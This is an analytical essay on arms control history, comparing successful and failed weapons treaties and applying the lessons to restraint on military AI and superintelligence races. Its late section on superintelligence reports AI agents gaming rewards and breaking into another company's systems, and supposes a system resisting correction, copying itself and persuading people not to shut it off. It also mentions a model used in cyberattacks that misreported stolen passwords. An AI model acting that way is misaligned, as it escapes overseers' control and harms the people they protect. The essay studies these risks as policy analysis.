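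Bad relations could also explain the failure, but this explanation is weaker for the first talks than for the 1980s. The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments had signed SALT II, a further agreement on long-range missiles, that June. In the 1980s, Reagan wanted missile defences in space, which gave his officials a reason to avoid a ban on space weapons whether or not they could verify it.

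Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies in this way, counting some twice because they changed over time. Modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and recent space technology fall into the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread. Among these, states have concluded a treaty only on biotechnology, and it has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well.

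The pattern is clear, but the researchers who found it classified the technologies themselves, already knowing which ones had led to treaties. The prediction that distinguishable, narrowly used technologies are easiest to control also rests on only two of the 29 cases, whereas sixteen are distinguishable and widely used.

### Scoring 31 agreements

If governments designed verification around danger, the most dangerous weapons would have the strictest checks. Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this with the Alva Myrdal Centre's data on 31 agreements, during a two-day research event in April 2026. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100 based on six variables:

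- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how much access inspectors get;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them;
- what the agreement provides for national technical means;
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

START I, a 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69. New START scored 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74, and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons, though there were many exceptions.

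The scores depend on the weight of each variable. Miars and colleagues weighted access and the number of mechanisms at 2.0 each, and automatic inspections and the stages covered at 1.5 each. They gave less weight to independent inspectors and national technical means, which they regard as supporting arrangements. An agreement that relies on satellites therefore cannot score well, even if satellites are enough to verify it, as they mostly were for the ABM Treaty. Readers can adjust the weights in an online version of the tool and see how the rankings change.

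Different weights could easily erase the two-point difference between START I and New START. The gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention would probably remain, because the Convention has no inspectors. But the scale is a poor guide to how well the Convention or the Antarctic Treaty works. The Antarctic Treaty bans military activity on the continent and lets its leading members inspect one another's stations, yet it scored 17.35, slightly below the Convention.

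Miars and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other, whereas agreements with many members tend to have weaker ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits this explanation badly, because it had the fourth-highest score they report (48.82) even though Iran had to accept nearly all the inspections and the other parties almost none.

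### Whether verification or politics comes first

States usually make the political decision to seek a limit first, and verification then determines which limits are acceptable. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Satellites and sensors did not get worse after 2000, so something else must have caused the drop. Tefera and colleagues suggest that verified agreements require both sides to trust each other at a time when both feel very vulnerable.

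An arms control agreement probably doesn't require states to trust each other. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) points out that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still violating the ABM Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk. Each side needed to believe that the other would gain from a deal, and monitoring could provide much of the remaining assurance.

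Monitoring can also make a government more willing to risk an agreement. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book based on about 225 agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a rival state makes agreement more likely, even when nobody knows whether the new leaders are more cooperative. A government that had been sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure. It may then try a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring in case its old suspicion was right. The INF Treaty fits this account, since American officials were still arguing in September 1987 about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

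But detecting a violation does not guarantee a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States typically avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. The Krasnoyarsk radar case partly supports this claim, because the United States complained publicly but stayed in the ABM Treaty.

Technical work can still prepare the way for a political decision. American officials asked a weapons laboratory to study monitoring at missile factories in late 1983, just after the INF talks collapsed. The laboratory began to focus on specific designs in 1986, the year before the treaty was signed. Scientists from both blocs also spent two decades working on methods to monitor a nuclear test ban, separately from the political negotiations. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019)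 credits these scientists with creating a shared understanding of the options.

People lose that expertise without practice. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) warns that, now that New START has ended, negotiators may lack the skills they need when governments next want a treaty.

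## Which conditions separate the weapons that were restrained from those that were not?

All five cases between 1963 and 1993 ended in agreement, so they are a poor guide to what causes restraint. Some of the treaties followed a frightening crisis, for example, but other crises have led to no treaty. The United States helped negotiate all five, but it also took part in the best-known failures.

A single treaty reached without a condition shows that the condition is not necessary for restraint. Showing that a condition is not sufficient requires a case where it was present and restraint still failed, but researchers have often left failures out. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, think this neglect is one reason nobody has convincingly explained why appeals to treat nuclear weapons as a threat to all humanity keep failing.

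Two failed attempts at restraint make good comparisons because the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged formal offers in both. In 1946 they discussed putting atomic energy under international control, and in 1970 they discussed banning missiles with multiple warheads.

### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union surprised American diplomats by agreeing to a UN commission on atomic energy. It insisted that on security matters the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US State Department then asked a group of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of its thinking.

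The consultants thought that inspectors alone could not stop a country from building bombs, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have a large head start if the scheme collapsed.

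President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech the introduction to a revolutionary plan. Baruch had kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only in later stages.

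Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw the problem with this sequence. The Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages, he wrote, were that the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking the Soviets to disclose both before he decided whether to continue negotiating.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. They would then discuss how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have disarmed. According to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate replied that 30 countries had signed the 1925 ban on gas and germ warfare, yet the major powers had gone on building stocks. In *The Ambassador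 in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow complained that Gromyko's plan obscured "the basic issue, which is inspection".

The Soviet position on inspection shifted slightly that autumn. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned his government that it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on their cables, cautions that neither Stalin nor Molotov necessarily wanted a deal or thought one possible. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945.

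A Soviet diplomat's private remark supports that caution. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless.

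Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had more than enough causes. The United States was sending its troops home and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Many American officials also expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, described the industrial contest as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation", but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race and did not want foreigners inspecting his country. It is hard to imagine Soviet leaders feeling safe under inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States.

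### Multiple warheads and SALT I

Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each, or a cluster that fell around a single target. In the 1960s American engineers developed the bus, a small powered stage that sits on top of the rocket. After the main engines burn out, the bus changes course slightly before it releases each warhead, so one missile can hit several targets. Engineers call the warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

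MIRVs made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything can destroy only 500 silos. With three per missile, it needs just 667 missiles to attack all 1,000 silos and has 333 left over. Both governments then have reason to fire early in a crisis, before they lose their missiles.

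The United States first flight-tested its MIRV missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, in August 1968. It was several years ahead of the Soviet Union when the SALT talks began in November 1969. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. The American delegation then offered to ban MIRVs, including further flight tests, if inspectors could visit missile sites. The Soviet delegation refused inspectors and offered to ban making and deploying MIRVs, but not testing them.

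The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a MIRV ban that suited its own side. The American proposal to ban testing would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first MIRV test, when the Americans had nearly finished theirs. The Soviet proposal to ban production but not testing would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and nobody could have checked whether American factories were still making MIRVs. The US Joint Chiefs did not want any ban. The United States put its first Minuteman IIIs into silos in June 1970 and dropped its proposal that summer. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile.

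The United States had officially justified MIRVs mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty largely removed that reason, but the United States kept deploying them because they were also a cheap way to cover more targets. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973. Its larger missiles could carry more warheads, and by the early 1980s the 308 heaviest could deliver about 3,000, nearly three for every American silo. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world".

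### The seven cases compared

A question mark shows that the evidence is mixed or that informed people disagreed.

| Case | Low military utility | Verification | Shared trauma | Technological stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atmospheric tests, 1963: agreed** | Yes (?): both sides could test underground, though the US Joint Chiefs valued atmospheric tests | Yes: other countries could detect explosions from outside | Yes: fallout and the Cuban missile crisis | No: both expected more tests to improve their weapons |
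| **Biological weapons, 1972: agreed** | Yes (?): true for Washington, uncertain for Moscow | No: no inspectors, and laboratories could hide weapons work | No: the scandals of the 1960s were mainly American | No (?): Soviet scientists promised new kinds of weapon |
| **Missile defence, 1972: agreed** | Partly (?): existing defences could not stop a full attack, but future ones might | Yes: satellites could see the large radars | No: no disaster involved missile defence | Partly (?): attackers could cancel a defence cheaply, perhaps only for a time |
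| **Intermediate-range missiles, 1987: agreed** | No (?): the missiles worked, but others could hit most of the same targets | Yes: inspectors, data exchanges and satellites | Partly (?): the alarms of 1983 affected Reagan, but the public did not know of some | No: Moscow had no equivalent of the Pershing II near the United States |
| **Chemical weapons, 1993: agreed** | Yes (?): true for the superpowers by 1991, but not for every owner | Yes: declarations and inspectors | Partly (?): Halabja caused outrage, but serious talks had already begun | Partly (?): masks blunted gas, but it still slowed armies |
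| **Atomic energy, 1946: failed** | No: Washington relied on the bomb and Moscow wanted one | No: the two sides could not agree on inspection | Yes (?): a world war and Hiroshima, though Stalin seemed less alarmed | No: Washington expected to stay ahead and Moscow to catch up |
| **Multiple warheads, 1970: failed** | No: they were a cheap way to hit more targets | Partly (?): radar could follow flight tests, but satellites could not count warheads inside a missile | No: no disaster involved them | No: the United States was several years ahead |

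Shared trauma is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. The two treaties of 1972 did not follow a shared disaster. The 1946 talks on controlling atomic weapons failed even though tens of millions of people had just died in a war and single bombs had destroyed two cities.

Stalemate does not look necessary either, because three of the five treaties came about with little sign of it. We cannot tell from these cases whether it is sufficient, because none is a clear example of stalemate. Even missile defence, which people usually explain this way, was only a partial stalemate.

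States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without a way to verify compliance, though the Soviet biological programme shows that a signature alone guaranteed little. The failed attempt to ban MIRVs suggests that verification is not sufficient for an agreement. Both countries could have watched for new flight tests, but the United States did not want to halt its MIRV programme at a point that the Soviet Union would accept.

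Low military utility comes closest to separating the agreements from the failures. The weapons in both failures were clearly useful, while those covered by every treaty except the INF Treaty were at least arguably of little military use. But low utility was not enough to ensure compliance, since the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons ban, unless Soviet leaders saw a use for germ weapons that the Americans had missed.

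A rule that combines two conditions fits better. Each of the five agreements either covered a weapon of low utility or had good verification, and neither of the two failed talks clearly met either condition. This makes sense, because a government can tolerate some cheating on a weapon it hardly needs, and can give up a valuable one if it will catch cheating in time. But the rule is easy to fit after the fact, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows which talks succeeded.

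### What each side kept

The INF Treaty is easier to understand given the other missiles and aircraft that the superpowers kept. The other four treaties also left them a substitute. They moved their nuclear tests underground. They could answer a germ or gas attack with nuclear weapons, and deter a missile attack by threatening to retaliate instead of trying to shoot the missiles down. Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons to fall back on, has not joined the chemical weapons ban.

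In 1946 the atomic bomb was the only weapon the United States had that could offset the Soviet army in Europe. If the Soviet Union had promised never to build a bomb, it would have had to rely on its army, which could not reach the United States.

A weapon may add little to a state's power because the state has a substitute for it, so this hypothesis mostly explains where low utility comes from. It is hard to test because almost every state has some other weapon that an analyst can usually call a substitute. The analyst therefore has to specify the weapon's purpose first. If MIRVs were for retaliation, then submarines, bombers and single-warhead missiles were good substitutes in 1970, and the hypothesis wrongly predicts a ban. But if MIRVs were for hitting many targets cheaply, they had no substitute, and the hypothesis correctly predicts that states would not ban them.

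States do not always need a substitute before they give up a weapon. South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs and dismantled them around 1990 without replacing them. The war in Namibia and Angola that had helped to justify the bombs was ending, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power.

In both failures, one side was also well ahead. Only the United States had the bomb in 1946, and it had tested MIRVs by 1970. The INF talks fit this pattern too, since Moscow rejected Reagan's zero option before the American missiles arrived and accepted similar terms afterwards. But Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, which may also explain the change.

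The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 seems to contradict this pattern, because most of its members promised never to acquire a weapon that five states were allowed to keep. Many had no realistic prospect of building one, and some, such as West Germany and Japan, were protected by American nuclear weapons instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They did not share this position in 1946.

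### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre group the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a limit depends on how a state weighs the weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising relations between states. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it, whether others can check compliance, and how many countries must join.

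The scheme explains why governments banned gas but not nuclear weapons. It is less useful for hard cases, because it gives no way to weigh a weapon's value against its horror. In 1946 the bomb was both highly valuable and horrifying, and governments put its value first. MIRVs and some of the missiles that the INF Treaty abolished were both destabilising and valuable, yet governments banned only the INF missiles.

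**Few parties.** Lamberth and Scharre argue that limits are easier when fewer countries have to agree. But having few parties is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, while only two countries really mattered in 1946 and only two took part in the SALT talks. Having few parties probably helps most with complicated rules, such as the ABM Treaty's limits on radars, which would be hard to negotiate among dozens of governments.

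**Reciprocity.** James Morrow's study of 48 wars showed how often wartime violations bring violations in return. It also found that treaties helped enemies settle on the same rule, and that democracies were somewhat slower to drop a rule after the enemy had broken it. These results fit the use of gas better than the possession of weapons. An army notices a gas attack at once, but the United States took about twenty years to learn the extent of the Soviet germ programme, so it could not have answered in kind. The Soviet Union also had no atomic bombs in 1946 to give up in exchange for American ones.

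Armed forces may accept a ban more readily before they have deployed a weapon and come to rely on it. Lamberth and Scharre count lasers designed to blind, nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases on the moon among the early bans that have held, but few governments badly wanted any of these. Early bans on more useful weapons did worse. The 1899 ban on gas shells failed in the First World War, and a 1907 rule against bombing "undefended" cities was based on the expectation that air defences would work much better than they did. MIRVs were not yet deployed when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in April 1970, but by then the important tests were nearly complete.

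States that decide early also do so before anyone knows how useful a weapon will be. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that early rules are weak because states are uncertain about the risks and some have far more of the technology than others. In this theory, agreement becomes easier as the uncertainty fades, but by then industries, habits and the weak early rules have made the technology harder to change. Rabitz illustrates the theory with nuclear power and synthetic biology, so it still needs to be tested on weapons.

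### Sears's theory

Nathan Sears looked to how governments describe a threat to explain why some weapons were restrained and others were not. In the doctoral dissertation he finished shortly before his death in 2023, he argued that great powers act together against a danger to humanity only when they agree that it threatens humanity. The view that humanity needs protection from the technology competes with the view that the nation must get it before its rivals do.

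Sears identified three variables that decide which account wins:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
- how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what interests they have;
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

Conditions were less favourable to restraint for atomic energy in 1946 than for biological weapons in 1969. In 1946 the war had just destroyed the old balance of power, and the American monopoly on the bomb was temporary. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and Truman was only half persuaded that international control was necessary. Zaidi and Dafoe note that many American scientists who favoured international control were busy fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy at home. By 1969 the two superpowers were approaching nuclear parity. The White House listened to scientists who opposed biological weapons,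 and the defense secretary agreed with much of what they said.

The third variable fits the biological case less well. Nixon privately relied on nuclear retaliation, which is a national-security argument, and the Soviet leadership signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its programme. In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Convention should count as a success at all, given the scale of Soviet cheating.

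Belfield also asks whether Sears overlooked the limits on missile defence as an example of great-power consensus. The ABM Treaty fits the theory poorly because McNamara and its other American supporters defended it mostly on national security grounds. The INF Treaty is a more mixed case, because NATO governments wanted the SS-20s gone for their own safety, but Reagan and Gorbachev also both believed that nuclear weapons endangered everyone.

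Sears's theory is compatible with these treaties because he counted an attempt to protect humanity as a failure if states did not do enough to reduce or remove the danger. The ABM Treaty preserved nuclear deterrence, and the INF Treaty left tens of thousands of warheads in place. Neither ended the threat of nuclear war, so they do not contradict his claim that national rivalry prevents states from ending it. However, they do contradict the broader claim that governments must stop thinking in terms of national security before they will limit a weapon.

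If the high standard defines failure as an inadequate response, some of the connection between rivalry and failure follows from the definition. A fairer test would judge how leaders described the threat before looking at what they did. Nixon's private remarks and the Soviet records suggest that, under this test, the biological weapons case would look much more like the ABM Treaty.

### How the bomb became locked in

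The failure of 1946 became harder to reverse with time. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, traces how governments adopted the bomb and then came to depend on it. When the bomb was new, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. By the time most of them accepted that it did, states had built armies, alliances and war plans around it. A technology is easiest to control when people know least about the harm it will do, a problem that scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma.

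The article's second argument is that the way people perceive the risk of nuclear weapons always tempts them to put off disarmament. Many people believe that these weapons make major wars less frequent, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. Nobody knows the real figure, but if it were 0.5 percent, a leader in office for eight years would face a risk of about 4 percent, while the risk would be about 39 percent over a century and about 92 percent over 500 years. Each generation can therefore delay disarmament, enjoy the supposed benefit, and leave most of the danger to later ones.

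Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, writes that nuclear weapons have become part of how the states that own them see themselves, which makes them harder to give up than military arguments alone would suggest.

Governments can reverse lock-in, as they did when they banned gas after stockpiling it for most of a century, but gas had never been central to armies' plans. Reversal is much harder when a weapon is central, as with MIRVs. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have removed MIRVs from land-based missiles. The treaty never came into force, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

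### Why New START ended

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. They extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, the longest extension it allowed.

Monitoring under New START broke down before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026) names the war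 in Ukraine and American worries about whether 1,550 warheads were enough as China built up its own forces as the main obstacles.

New START ended even though it had some of the most thorough verification of any arms agreement. The United States and Russia had valued the weapons throughout, but their relations with each other had changed, and so had the number of rivals that the United States had to plan for.

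The ABM and INF treaties ended after the United States began to worry about countries outside them, North Korea in the case of the ABM Treaty and China in the case of the INF Treaty. New START has also ended. All three had two main parties, whereas the test ban and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons have many members and remain in force. Having two parties made it easier to agree on detailed limits, but neither party could use the treaty to limit a third country. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two-party treaties also covered weapons that their owners valued more, and New START would have needed a new agreement to continue.

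China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and it has refused to negotiate limits until they make deep cuts. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear peers. One reason is that the United States and Russia might each insist on having as many warheads as the other two countries combined, and both demands could be met only if China had none.

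## Do rival states have little to gain from advanced AI?

Of the four proposed conditions, low military utility came closest to separating the weapons states gave up from those they kept. Advanced AI fits this condition poorly, because armed forces already use it and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Some researchers nevertheless think superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would be useless to the state that built it because nobody could control it.

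A technological stalemate would also require American and Chinese leaders to believe that further work on AI will bring neither side a lasting advantage. The pace of progress in 2026 gave them little reason to believe this.

### What AI is worth to armed forces and economies

Project Maven, a US military programme, uses AI to pick out vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone and satellite images. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that American operators, sceptical at first, were by then helping to develop the system and using it to identify battlefield targets. In 2025 NATO bought its own version, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. The software is useful for intelligence as well as targeting because it can sort through far more images than analysts can.

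In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some drones now carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the link.

AI can also do some of the work in a cyberattack that people used to do. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Some of the passwords the model reported obtaining did not work.

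That kind of error is common. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that AI models invent facts and perform badly in conditions unlike their training, and that these failures are hard to explain or reliably fix. American scientists made a similar complaint about germ weapons in 1969. But a commander can use unreliable software for jobs where a person checks the result, or where a failed attempt does little harm, such as guessing passwords.

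The economic stakes are larger still. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. In China, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

Such spending shows what companies expect to earn, and they may be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

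None of the weapons in the five treaties had a civilian market of this kind. A country that destroyed its nerve gas kept its chemical industry, but a broad limit on AI would take away products that people already use.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have come closest to negotiating limits on military AI in the talks on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states have used to restrict landmines and ban lasers designed to blind. The Convention's 128 members decide by consensus.

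Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

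The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Stop Killer Robots gives its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

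Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a leading military power, led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Two of the countries with the most to gain from such weapons obstructed it. This is what one would expect if military utility drives decisions about restraint, although both governments could still accept a protocol that does not restrict their own programmes.

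### A superintelligence its builder cannot control

A country that spreads a contagious disease as a weapon may infect its own people. Superintelligence might be a weapon of this kind. If so, even a government that cared only about its own power would have no use for it.

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding them for results, and Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might resist correction, copy itself to other computers or persuade people not to switch it off, and its builder would be in as much danger as everyone else.

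A government that was certain it would lose control of a superintelligence would not need a treaty to stop it from building one. But nobody is certain, so whether a government would hold back without a treaty depends largely on how much risk it would accept. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

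A calculation simpler than their model shows what this implies. Suppose that a state is sure to finish first if it races and sure to lose to its rival if it does not. It values a safe victory at 1, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −*C*. Racing is then worth:

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × *C*

This falls below zero only when *C* is greater than about 5.7, so the state should hold back if it thinks catastrophe is at least six times as bad as victory is good. Most people would put human extinction far above that, but a leader who thinks defeat would be almost as bad as extinction would still race.

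The precedent of biological weapons is not reassuring either. The Soviet Union included smallpox in its arsenal even though an outbreak could have spread back across its own border.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against racing to build superintelligence, using two premises held by people who want the United States to build it first, as it built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which requires a very sudden leap in power and a way to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are well informed and put their own survival first.

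If both premises are true, a rival has good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It might attack data centres and chip factories, accepting some risk of nuclear war to avoid permanent defeat. If the rival can steal the technology, it has less need to attack, but then the builder loses its lead. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the builder could avoid these outcomes. The rival could be unaware of what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The builder could hide the project, but this would be hard because it needs so many buildings and people and so much electricity. Or the rival could think it might win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

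A builder that avoided war would then have to keep control of the system. Superintelligence would have to improve extremely fast to defeat every army and every other AI system, and methods that controlled one version might fail on the next. Finally, the few people in charge of a system that could overpower China could also use it to overpower the rest of the United States and end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

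Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with the following payoffs, here with country A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. The expected value to A of holding back is 10*p*, and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore hold back if *p* is greater than one ninth, or about 11 percent. With payoffs like these, a state needs very little confidence in its rival to hold back, and Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be sufficient.

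The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, because the winner would probably keep control and dominate its rival, A should hold back only if *p* is greater than one half. If it were 12, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, because victory would be better for A than mutual restraint and A should race whatever it expects B to do.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which building superintelligence is rational. In this case, the US government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the perceived chance of China building one below 10 percent.

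### Do the premises hold?

The easiest premise to doubt is that advanced AI would give a state a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that a very advanced system might defeat a country with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. A rival could catch up by stealing the model. The paper puts AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while keeping out the most capable state hackers would take level 5.

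If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, states have less reason to race for it, but also less reason to attack a rival that does. Katzke and Futerman accept this, since they set out only to show that the case for racing undermines itself. Their argument therefore has little force for a government that wants better AI the way it wants better aircraft. Such a government could move towards superintelligence one useful model at a time without deciding to race for it.

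Governments may also be less well informed than the argument requires. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for lack of concrete evidence. This would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. A leader could believe it is important to win at AI without believing that AI could escape human control.

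The danger to democracy is real but may not deter the people who make the decision. A president who approved the project might expect to be among those in charge of it, and China's leaders do not govern a democracy.

Loss of control is the strongest part of the argument, because it threatens the builder even if no rival attacks and no coup follows. It also doesn't depend entirely on the first premise, since a system could do its builder terrible harm without being able to defeat every army.

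### Could narrower AI be the substitute?

In most of the earlier cases, states gave up a weapon but kept something else that served the same purpose. States that gave up superintelligence could still keep AI that sorts satellite images, guides drones, defends networks and designs medicines. Katzke and Futerman's proposal would allow this. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is spreading through the whole economy. A project to build superintelligence would be easier to separate from other AI work, and no economy depends on it yet. They suggest leaving autonomous drones, automated hacking and systems that could design germ weapons to separate agreements.

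Whether narrower AI is a good substitute depends on what a government wants superintelligence for. If it wants faster growth or better intelligence gathering, narrower systems can provide much of that. If it wants protection from a rival's superintelligence, the rival's restraint would provide it. But a government that wants lasting dominance over all other countries has no substitute, because nothing narrower would achieve that.

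Today's AI systems, the substitute, can also lead to the more advanced AI that states would be giving up. When the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground, continued underground testing could not turn into atmospheric testing. But the models that now write software and find security flaws are general-purpose, and developers also use them to build better models. A state that kept only today's systems might give up very little at first, but it would have to stop improving them at some point, even though the next improvement would usually be worth having. An agreement would need a line that both sides could recognise before either crossed it.

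### How far apart are the United States and China?

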